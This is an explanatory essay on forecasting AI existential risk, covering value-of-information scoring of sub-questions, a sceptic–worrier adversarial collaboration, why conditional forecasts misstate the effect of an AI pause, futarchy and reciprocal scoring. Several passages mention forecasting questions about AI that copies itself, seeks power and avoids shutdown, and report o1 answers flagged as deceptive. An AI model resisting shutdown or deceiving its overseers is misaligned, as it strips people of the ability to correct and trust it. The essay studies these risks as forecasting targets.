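A sub-question is worth asking if the forecaster can't already guess the answer and the answer would move her forecast of the ultimate question. Value of information combines the two. Call the ultimate question U and the sub-question c. The forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(c), and P(U | c), the chance of U if the answer to c is yes. The chance of U if the answer is no then follows by arithmetic. The formula is

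VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For yes-or-no questions,

D[q, p] = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Suppose that a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. She thinks a sub-question has a 20% chance of a yes, which would raise her forecast to 30%. A no must then lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The move to 30% is worth 0.222 bits and the move to 5% is worth 0.024 bits, so

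VOI = 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits

No sub-question could remove more than her total uncertainty about the ultimate question, which is −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or 0.469 bits. The sub-question removes 0.064 bits, or 14% of the total. McCaslin and colleagues mainly report this percentage because it lets them compare someone who starts at 10% with someone who starts at 0.1%.

They use the logarithmic score rather than the Brier score. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and value of information is the improvement in that score she can expect from learning the answer to a sub-question. The choice of score makes little difference in the example, where the sub-question would cut her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08, an 11% improvement. It matters much more when probabilities are tiny. Moving from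 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase, which is large on a logarithmic scale, but both numbers are close to zero on the Brier scale.

Consistency also limits how much a yes can raise a forecast. The chance that both c and U happen can't be higher than the chance of U, so P(U | c) can't be higher than P(U) / P(c). In the example, a yes could not raise the forecast above 50%. A forecaster who starts at one in a million can consistently believe there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that she will learn something that raises her forecast to 0.1%.

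### What the raters found informative

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, then about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist of 13, two of which came from Metaculus. Seven of them later rated eight popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold and two interview questions that had missed the shortlist, bringing the total to 13 interview questions and ten platform questions. Eleven worried experts also took part, but each answered only three or six of the shortlisted questions.

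By the superforecasters' estimates, the average interview question for 2030 was nine times as informative as the average platform question for that year (p = .025). For later dates the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). The table shows, for some of the questions, the share of each group's uncertainty about extinction that knowing the answer would remove.

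| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million unintended deaths by 2050 and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
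| By 2030, experts expect extinction-level pathogens to be possible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high and safety indicators are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform: OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% | not asked |
| Platform: AI passes a long Turing test before 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
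| Platform: AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

"Aligned" here means that an AI system reliably pursues the goals its developers intended.

The nine-fold advantage probably overstates what the interviews achieved. The eight superforecasters had already helped choose the shortlist, so most of the interview questions in the comparison had been screened for informativeness, while the platform questions had been selected only for popularity. As a check, the researchers also shortlisted two questions that had done badly in the first round. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the platform questions. Asking experts for events and then discarding the uninformative ones may work well, but there is little sign that an expert's suggestion is usually better than a popular question. The quick first round wasn't a very good filter, since the question that eventually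 scored highest had failed it.

One superforecaster also produced most of the score for administrative disempowerment. This person gave extinction a 0.1% chance and administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction forecast to 10% if the disempowerment happened. Learning the answer would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty on the logarithmic measure and about 5% on the Brier measure. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. Even without that one person's forecasts, the interview questions for 2030 would be about six times as informative as the platform ones. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers, because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

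### How the two groups differed

On average, the experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%. Events in which AI does visible harm would change the superforecasters' view most, while the experts would change theirs most depending on whether researchers manage to align AI. Both groups found the question about administrative disempowerment the most informative for 2030.

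The same answer can move the two groups in opposite directions. If nobody has built an aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI at all, while the experts presumably pictured a world with unaligned AGI. The question would be more informative if it were split in two, asking first whether AGI exists and then whether it is aligned.

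The experts would also learn much more from distant events. On average, the interview questions for 2050 and 2070 would remove 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions (p = .043). This makes it harder to learn about the long run from questions that settle soon. For the superforecasters, the averages were similar, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts would become more worried after a warning shot, which suggests that AI is dangerous but could also push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that such an event might not provoke much response. In a separate study, worried participants said that a series of escalating disasters would lower their estimate of the risk, mostly because people would react. A conditional forecast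 combines what an event reveals about the danger with the effect of people's reaction, so it can't show whether the event itself makes the world safer.

### Combining the events

Seven superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of answers to four informative questions about mass deaths, administrative disempowerment, power-seeking and cheap pathogens. On average, they would multiply their estimate of the chance of extinction by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did.

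Their average starting estimate rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024. Two people accounted for the whole rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may be events in between or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. If it was the exercise, this could be the unpacking effect from the last section. Both people roughly quadrupled their estimates before any of the four questions had resolved, a bigger change than a yes to most of the questions would have brought.

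### Limits of the method

The samples are very small. No difference between any two individual questions was large enough to rule out chance, so the ranking could easily change with other raters. The experts who suggested the questions and the superforecasters who rated them also differed in other ways besides their views of AI, such as how much practice they had at forecasting.

Tiny probabilities are hard to judge, and conditional ones are harder. Many forecasters first gave answers that broke the limit described above, implying that extinction and the sub-question's event together were more likely than extinction alone. The survey software asked them to revise these answers. The revisions made the numbers consistent, but the laboratory experiments showed that consistent numbers aren't necessarily accurate. McCaslin and colleagues note that researchers have little evidence on how well people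 make conditional forecasts, especially about events decades away.

The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they do. A forecaster could say that a disaster would multiply her estimate by ten, then find reasons to call it a special case when it happens. The researchers propose asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved.

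The work was also labor-intensive, requiring more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of rating. Experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. The researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for part of the work. Using prediction market prices instead of surveys is a less laborious way to measure informativeness.

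### Two months of argument between the worried and the unworried

A sub-question that is informative to one person may not bring her closer to someone who disagrees with her. The institute tested this in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a forum and in video calls, and had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

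The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are sub-questions whose answers would change someone's view. Most of the cruxes they tested were due to resolve by 2030.

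Neither group's estimates changed much. The median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments. The groups also disagreed about catastrophes with a lower death toll. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

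Small changes of belief may be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

### How little the best cruxes explained

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured each crux's value of discrimination, which is how much the disagreement between two people should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

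In an invented example of a perfect crux, Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, and Ben thinks the chance is 10%. They agree that the risk of catastrophe is 22% if it does and 2% if it doesn't, so Anna's overall estimate is 20% and Ben's is 4%. In 2030 their estimates will match, because they disagree only about whether the ability will appear. The real participants instead disagreed mostly about what events by 2030 would imply for the rest of the century.

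The Forecasting Research Institute argues that this should be expected, because if one question could settle a large disagreement, people would probably have found it already and would disagree less. That seems too strong, since Anna and Ben could fully understand each other and still have to wait until 2030. But it explains why an obvious crux is unlikely to remain undiscovered after years of public argument. The institute also doesn't know how the cruxes are related, so it can't say how much of the gap several of them would close together. The 5% is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could bring people much closer while the other leaves the gap unchanged.

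Asking separately whether and when an event would happen explained more of the disagreement than any single crux did. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). They also gave similar chances to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, but no question that resolves by 2030 can show which date is right.

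Other differences went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A comment on the institute's summary suggests that this follows from their position, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader noticed that the worried group's summary of its own view began with the point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' summary of that view left this point out. Nate Soares makes the same point in his criticism of Carlsmith's method. The omission suggests that the two sides understood each other less well than the researchers concluded.

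Splitting the question therefore showed where the two sides disagreed without settling the dispute. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that disagreement about existential risk most often stems from causal claims. A causal claim about the 2060s cannot be checked in 2030. However, the disagreement may matter less for policy than it seems from the numbers. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

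### Which sub-questions have resolved

Most of the questions from both studies don't resolve until 2030 or later, and the institute does not appear to have formally resolved any of them yet. The first one due from the interviews has a 2026 deadline and asks whether at least two of three things have happened: respectable journals have published three review articles written entirely by AI, three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering researchers say in a survey that they couldn't do their work without AI. The apps surely exist. Unless somebody runs the survey, the answer depends on the review articles, and it would be hard to establish that no human contributed to them.

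The revenue question is still open, but given how fast OpenAI and Anthropic have grown, a yes looks much more likely than the superforecasters' 33% or the experts' 17%. One slow period before 2030 could make the answer no.

The question about deceptive AI has arguably already resolved yes. One of the three ways it can do so requires only that a leading company publicly report deceptive behaviour, or something equivalent, by one of its most advanced systems. In December 2024, OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model said that monitoring had flagged a small share of the model's answers as deceptive. The expert who suggested the question had in mind a more serious event, a harmful act by a system in use that an investigation finds was not a mistake, so a strict resolver could wait for that. The superforecasters had given the question a 32% chance of resolving yes and said that a yes would, on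 average, multiply their estimate of extinction by 3.2. The institute could now ask them whether their estimate has risen that much.

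## Whether a pause in AI development would reduce risk, and whether it would be worth it

The experts in the last section said what they would believe if some event happened. A government considering a pause in AI development needs to know how much safer the world would be if it imposed one, which is a causal question. It must then decide whether the extra safety outweighs the downsides, which is a question of values.

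People use the word "pause" for very different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power that goes into AI, lasting until experts and policymakers are confident that more powerful systems can be safe. The forecasting question *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* counted a pause of any length, even one day, as long as one of the three companies announced a halt to all training runs above a certain size and gave safety as the reason.

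### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Consider a law that stops developers everywhere from training more capable models for several years. Suppose AI turns out to be evidently dangerous in 30% of possible futures (an invented figure), and governments are much more likely to pass the law in those futures.

| | Danger is evident (30%) | Danger is not evident (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 80% | 10% |
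| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 10% | 1% |

The pause halves the risk in both columns of the table. But a consistent forecaster who believes every number in the table will put the risk of catastrophe at 8.0% if there is a pause and 3.6% if there isn't. Anyone who mistook that difference for the effect of the pause would conclude that pausing more than doubles the risk.

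A pause happens in 31% of futures (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), and danger is evident in 24 of those 31 percentage points. No pause happens in the other 69%, and danger is evident in only 6 of the 69. So

risk given a pause = (24/31) × 10% + (7/31) × 1% = 8.0%
risk given no pause = (6/69) × 20% + (63/69) × 2% = 3.6%

The two forecasts describe different mixtures of futures. To find the effect, the forecaster has to keep the mixture at 30% and 70% under both policies:

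risk if governments always pause = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%
risk if they never pause = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Statisticians write the 8.0% as P(catastrophe | pause) and the 3.7% as P(catastrophe | do(pause)). The "do" means somebody imposes the pause whatever the circumstances, so the pause is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Some forecasters expect policy to respond to danger. In May 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI experts (Aldred 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*). The median participant gave the United States a 30% chance of restricting the computing power for training runs by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% otherwise. Changing the 80% in the top row of the table to 30%, and keeping the 10%, gives a risk of 6.1% with a pause and 6.5% without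 one, so a pause that halves the risk would look almost useless.

The distortion can also go the other way. Governments that managed to agree on a worldwide pause would probably be good at cooperating on other safety measures too. Forecasts of low risk given a pause would then partly reflect those governments' competence and make the pause look better than it is. Readers therefore can't correct for the distortion by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

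### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that separates the two parts of a policy question. In the version he sets out in *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might start from economic output and add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. Traders then bet on how each proposed policy would change that measure, and a proposal becomes law when the market clearly estimates that it would raise expected welfare.

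Hanson (2013) thinks that countries often adopt bad policies because governments ignore people who know better. Betting markets reward those people and take money from people who only think they know. He points out that racetrack odds do better than racetrack experts, and that betting markets were consistently more accurate than Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* works through 33 design issues.

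A vote on a pause would need two markets, one for bets on national welfare in, say, 2045 if the government adopts a pause, and one for bets on welfare if it doesn't. Once the government had decided, the organisers would refund every bet in the market whose condition wasn't met. In defining welfare, voters would already have decided how much growth they would give up for a given gain in safety.

Nobody would be left to collect a winning bet on extinction, so market prices would mostly reflect a pause's effects on less severe outcomes.

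### Whether prices can measure an effect

The more general objection is that called-off bets produce the misleading 8.0% and 3.6%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, illustrates this with an invented example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power influences both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack. The market price links the attack to the winner, although electing her would not have caused it.

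The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight took up the argument in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, which discusses a market where people bet internet points on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Clashes between NATO and Russian planes could explain the gap. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might have sent tanks as well.

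Careful timing helps a little. If traders bet on a catastrophe in the next 20 years, conditional on a pause next month, a later catastrophe can't have caused the pause. But a hidden warning sign could still cause both.

Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the problem remains under futarchy, where market prices determine the decision and no politician has secret reasons. Its example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin's contracts have the higher price and refund the bets on the other.

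Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If somebody discovers that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and the trader will win. If somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers won't flip it and the trader will get her money back. A pause with very uncertain effects resembles coin B. The early price would be too favourable to the pause, because traders expect refunds if it turns out to be a bad idea.

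Dynomight also proves that no change in the payouts can solve this as long as the organisers cancel bets below some price. A cancelled bet returns the same money whatever the policy would have done, so a trader's beliefs about those cases can't affect the price she will pay, even though those cases affect how good the policy is on average.

### Replies to the objection

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly wrong. He attributes this to new information coming out after traders set prices but before anyone decides. He proposes opening a market just before each moment when the government could act, with "wait and decide later" as one of the options. An experiment by Bolton Bailey gives him some support. Bailey ran the coin market with real participants and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. People bid B far above A at first, but the prices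 were right by the close.

Hanson's remedy, applied to the table, is to ask the question once everybody can see which column the world is in. If danger is evident, the forecasts are 10% with a pause and 20% without. If it isn't, they are 1% and 2%. Both pairs show the true effect, which is that a pause halves the risk. The method works as long as traders know everything that will affect both the decision and the risk.

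Hanson wants people with inside information to trade (*Decision Selection Bias*). In AI, most of those people work at the companies a pause would stop. Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026) suggests that these companies could run internal markets and give employees money that they must use for trading.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision and nobody outside it has private information. Suppose a bailout would help the economy if a crisis were coming. No trader knows exactly how the economy is doing, and each tries to learn from the others. Approval of the bailout would suggest that many traders have seen signs of a crisis, so they expect welfare to be lower if it is approved. The market may then reject a useful policy because adopting it would be bad news.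 It may also make the opposite mistake and approve a useless giant bronze bull in Times Square, because only a country confident of its prosperity would build one.

A pause raises the same problem as the bailout. If traders believe that a market would approve a pause only when many people have private evidence of danger, they will expect worse outcomes with a pause than without one. This bias is largest when people's information about the danger is poor and scattered, as it is for AI risk.

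The evidence from real markets is limited, as *Futarchy is parasitic* acknowledges. Ford ran conditional markets on which car features would interest customers in market research, and the cheaper contracts were priced far too optimistically. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature if it had some merit, but Ford may also have refunded some of those bets.

### Deciding at random

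Randomised trials solve the same problem in medicine. Dynomight suggests that a decision-maker promise to roll a 20-sided die. On 19 of the results, the organisers refund everyone and the government chooses its policy freely. On the remaining result, a coin flip decides the policy and the bets count. Traders would then bet on the effect of a pause chosen at random, and with the numbers in the table they would arrive at 3.7% and 7.4%.

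It matters that the bets count only when the government flips a coin to decide whether to pause. If it does this 5% of the time but every bet counts, the forecasts become 7.6% with a pause and 3.7% without, hardly better than before.

Hanson prefers to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that the market approves, since cancelling a change does less harm than making one nobody wanted. A reader of his post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and the table suggests that they would. Among futures in which governments want a pause, the risk is 15.9% if chance cancels it and 8.0% if it goes ahead, which correctly shows that the pause halves the risk. If the forecast without a pause also includes all the futures in which nobody wanted one, it is 3.8%, and the pause looks harmful again.

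If a government used Dynomight's die to decide on a pause, the overall risk in the table would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, because the coin sometimes cancels a pause when the danger is evident. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, that would be an expected 2.5 million deaths. The information could be worth the added risk. A government that learned that a pause halves the risk, and always paused as a result, would cut the risk from 4.9% to 3.7%. But a president would probably struggle to explain to voters why a coin flip had cancelled the pause.

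Settling bets only at random also makes manipulation cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic* gives an invented example in which two contractors compete for government work, bets count 1% of the time, and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. The worse contractor could profitably spend about 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price, because its bets would almost always be refunded. An AI company facing a pause would have the same incentive and a lot of money to bet.

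Hanson's remedies look adequate for frequent government decisions with modest stakes and mostly public information. A pause has none of those features, so a market price would be weak evidence about its effect.

### What forecasters have said about AI policy

The questions platforms have asked are mostly conditional forecasts with no randomisation. One, in Metaculus's Conditional Cup tournament, asked whether a developer would pause training because of a dangerous capability if a language model passed a test of "autonomous replication and adaptation" before 2025, and also if none did. A model with that ability could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The 28 forecasters put the chance of a pause at 3% if a model passed and 1% if none did. Metaculus ruled that no model had passed, so it annulled the first forecast and scored only the second, and no pause occurred. The interesting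 claim, that such a result would triple the chance of a pause, was therefore never scored.

Participants in the 2023 workshop considered the effects of policies as well as their causes. Groups of five or six discussed a rule to stop AI agents from calling language models in ways that would let them improve themselves. They put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the rule and 67% with it. Adding a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models lowered their estimate to 60%. Aldred concluded that working for such rules could have a high impact.

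Treating the fall from 90% to 67% as the rule's effect assumes that the worlds where the rule passes are otherwise typical. They could easily be unusual, since the participants gave the rule a 7% chance by 2027. The true effect could be larger if governments adopt the rule after a frightening incident, or smaller if only very competent governments adopt it. Even if the rule causes the full 23-point fall, a campaign that raised its chance of passing by 10 percentage points would lower the chance of self-improvement by only 2.3 points.

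They also gave a 15% chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after the workshop, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the order counted, the forecast's Brier score was a poor 0.72. Political forecasts are among the few parts of the pause question that can be checked within a few years, and this one suggests that even informed people can misjudge how quickly governments will act.

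The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that forecasters consider a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. This suggests that the speed of progress matters, but it can't show how much a pause would reduce the risk. A pause might not cut the risk by four-fifths, because progress could also be slow if researchers had hit a technical obstacle, which might put dangerous systems out of reach for everybody. Under a legal pause, the knowledge and the chips would still exist, and somebody could break the law.

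### Scoring forecasts of an effect

A forecaster can instead answer the causal question directly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes asking how the chances of various outcomes would change if a government implemented a policy immediately, with everything else the same. Because the question assumes the pause, the pause is not evidence about the danger or the people in charge, and forecasters don't have to estimate how likely it is to pass.

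Nobody will ever see the outcome of a hypothetical policy, so Karger and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts without it, using a method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams that don't communicate. Each team estimates the policy's effect and predicts the other team's median estimate, and the organisers score the prediction as soon as both teams have finished. If each team expects the other to try to estimate the effect accurately, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the effect.

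Suppose one team predicts that the other team's median estimate will be a 3-point reduction in risk from a pause, and the actual median is 4 points. The first team's error is one point, and the team learns this the next day instead of in 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that could be checked against real outcomes. Forecasters scored on predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. The method was partly a response to a problem with conditional markets, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* illustrates using mask mandates. Governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is getting worse, so deaths could be higher with a mandate even if masks work.

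Agreement between the teams does not prove that they are right, because both could share the same mistake. Karger and colleagues say this danger is more serious for the effects of policies, because no outcome will ever correct the mistake. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, for example, so two teams could agree closely on an estimate that is much too low. Skill at predicting outcomes over a few months may also be weak evidence of skill at estimating the effect of a ten-year pause. Collusion would ruin the scores too, as would forecasters giving a lazy answer because they expect everybody else to give it.

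Consistency is easier to check. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes a forecaster who first gives an event a 10% chance. She then estimates the chance of each answer to a related question, and the chance of the event given each answer. Combining these estimates gives 13%, so she has to change one of her numbers or explain the difference. Similarly, the table above implies an overall risk of 4.9%, given how governments would behave, so someone who accepts it would contradict herself if she also said 10%.

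We can therefore score a causal forecast on its consistency, its agreement with another careful team's forecast, and any intermediate events it predicts, but not on its estimate of the effect's size.

### How much a pause may cost

Suppose that everybody accepts the table, so a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 7.4% to 3.7%. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the pause. For someone who weighs losses by their probability, the pause is worth it if

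C < (7.4% − 3.7%) × L = 3.7% of L

Forecasts give the probability of a catastrophe, but judging how bad it would be compared with the downsides of preventing it is at least partly a matter of values.

As a rough calculation, if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, 3.7% of that loss is 296 million lives. If each year of pause delays medical advances that would have saved six million people, about a tenth of everyone who dies in a year, then a pause of up to 49 years would save more lives than it lost.

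People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the pause for moral reasons that no forecast would change. Someone who also counts the future generations that would never be born might treat the loss as a hundred times larger and accept a hundred times as much harm from the pause. Another person might hold that a government that blocks a treatment bears more responsibility for the deaths than one that fails to prevent a disaster. If she gives deaths from the pause 20 times the weight, the longest pause she would accept is about two and a half years. A third might discount deaths that are decades away.

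The answer also depends heavily on the forecast of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. If a pause would halve the risk, the worried forecast would justify giving up 10% of what would otherwise be at stake, and the sceptical one 0.06%. If each year of delay again means six million lives lost, and only people alive now count, that is more than a century of delay on the worried forecast and less than ten months on the sceptical one. These sums overstate the benefit of very short pauses, since a pause of a few months would probably not halve the risk.

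A government also has other uses for its money. Karger and colleagues recommend comparing policies by how many percentage points of risk they remove, and then by points per dollar. The policy with the best ratio isn't always the best choice. In their example, a $1 million policy reduces risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and a $1 billion policy by 5%. The $1 million policy has the best ratio, but a government that can spend up to $100 million should choose the $100 million policy.

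### Words that mix fact and value

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate as easily as Hanson's scheme requires. Terms used in the pause debate support his doubt. The proposed treaty would end its moratorium when experts are confident that AI is safe, but deciding how low the risk must be is a value judgement, as it is with the 2025 statement on superintelligence. That judgement depends on who bears the risk, what they get in return and whether they were consulted.

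Defining a term precisely may only hide the value judgement. The 2023 workshop defined a "moderate" AI catastrophe as a disaster that leads a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern. Anyone can check whether that has happened, but whether a disaster counts depends on what those officials care about. The participants put the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 at 80%, compared with 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

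The best remedy is to replace "safe" with an estimate of the risk and a limit on it. "It is safe to resume" becomes "the chance that resuming will kill a million people within a year is below 1 in 10,000". Experts can then argue about the chance and voters about the limit. The new claim still mixes fact and value, though less, because choosing to count deaths and not lost freedom is a value judgement.

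Values can also affect the estimates. Karger and colleagues admit that rankings of policies will inevitably mix the two, but they suggest a check in which one group judges a $10 billion asteroid-monitoring system as an existing programme and another judges it as a new proposal. If the aim is to save the most lives, both groups should give the same answer. A preference for whatever already exists would make their answers differ. The same check would work for a pause, by asking some people whether to start one and others whether to end one already in force.

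### The arguments over a pause

Most arguments for and against a pause concern how large the risk would be without one, how much of that risk a pause would remove, or what would be lost by pausing.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* disputes the first number. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction by AI has no comparable record, so analysts must choose a comparison by intuition. The wide gap between the sceptics and the worried participants is consistent with this. Supporters of a pause can answer that a government which doesn't pause is also relying on a guess that the risk is small. Opponents may reply that stopping an industry requires better grounds than leaving it alone. That is reasonable, but it is a view about who should bear the burden of proof, so better forecasts won't settle it.

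Supporters think a pause would give researchers time to learn how to control more powerful systems. They believe it could hold because governments have agreed to restrict dangerous technologies before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Opponents doubt that rival countries would comply, and some think the worst result would be a pause that only careful developers followed.

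Suppose a pause would halve the table's 7.4% risk to 3.7% if it held, but raise it by half to 11.1% if it failed. With a 60% chance of holding, the average risk is 6.7%, so the pause is worth only 0.7% of the loss, compared with 3.7% if it were certain to hold. If the chance of holding is below 50%, the pause increases the risk. The workshop participants expected a milder side effect, more competition among developers. They put the chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 at 68% with limits on computing power and 51% without, because the limits would keep the leaders from racing ahead. But the group that discussed this thought slower progress would probably outweigh the extra competition. They also gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030.

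The downsides of a pause include delayed medicine and economic growth, and the power somebody would need to enforce it, which Dean Ball objected to in the debate over prohibiting superintelligence. Supporters reply that a pause would only delay most of AI's benefits, whereas extinction is permanent. This argument is persuasive for a short pause, but weaker for people who would die waiting and for a pause that no government ever dares to end.

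Abaluck proposes a compromise without a date chosen in advance. Several AI models with access to each company's code, training runs and research notes would forecast specific disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills a million people within a year of a model's release. A pause would begin when the forecast risk passed a threshold and end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. This would give opponents who fear a permanent pause a written rule for ending it.

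Abaluck concedes that the threshold is hard to set, though he thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action. He also concedes that knowing a regulation's effect would be more useful than knowing the level of risk. A 1% risk that a pause would remove might be a very good reason to pause, unlike a 10% risk that a pause couldn't lower.

The trigger could also distort the forecasts it relies on. Dynomight describes a market on whether a blogger will reinstate banned commenters if he reads their appeals. An assistant shows him only the appeals that are likely to succeed, and traders get their money back on the rest, so even a hopeless appeal can trade at a high price. Similarly, if regulators stop the most dangerous models, the released models will mostly be harmless. A forecaster scored only on released models could then give almost any model a low risk "if released"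 and be right nearly every time.

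## Language models that split forecasting questions before answering them

Abaluck's proposed trigger for a pause relies on AI models that forecast well, and having a model split each question first may improve its forecasts. The idea comes from work on factual questions. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced Self-Ask, a prompt that makes a language model write follow-up questions and answer them before it answers the original one. To decide which of two writers lived longer, for example, the model first writes and answers a question about each writer's age at death. In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how splitting affects faithfulness, meaning how well a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. The reasoning was more faithful when the model answered each sub-question without seeing the rest of the problem, though its answers were somewhat less accurate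 than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

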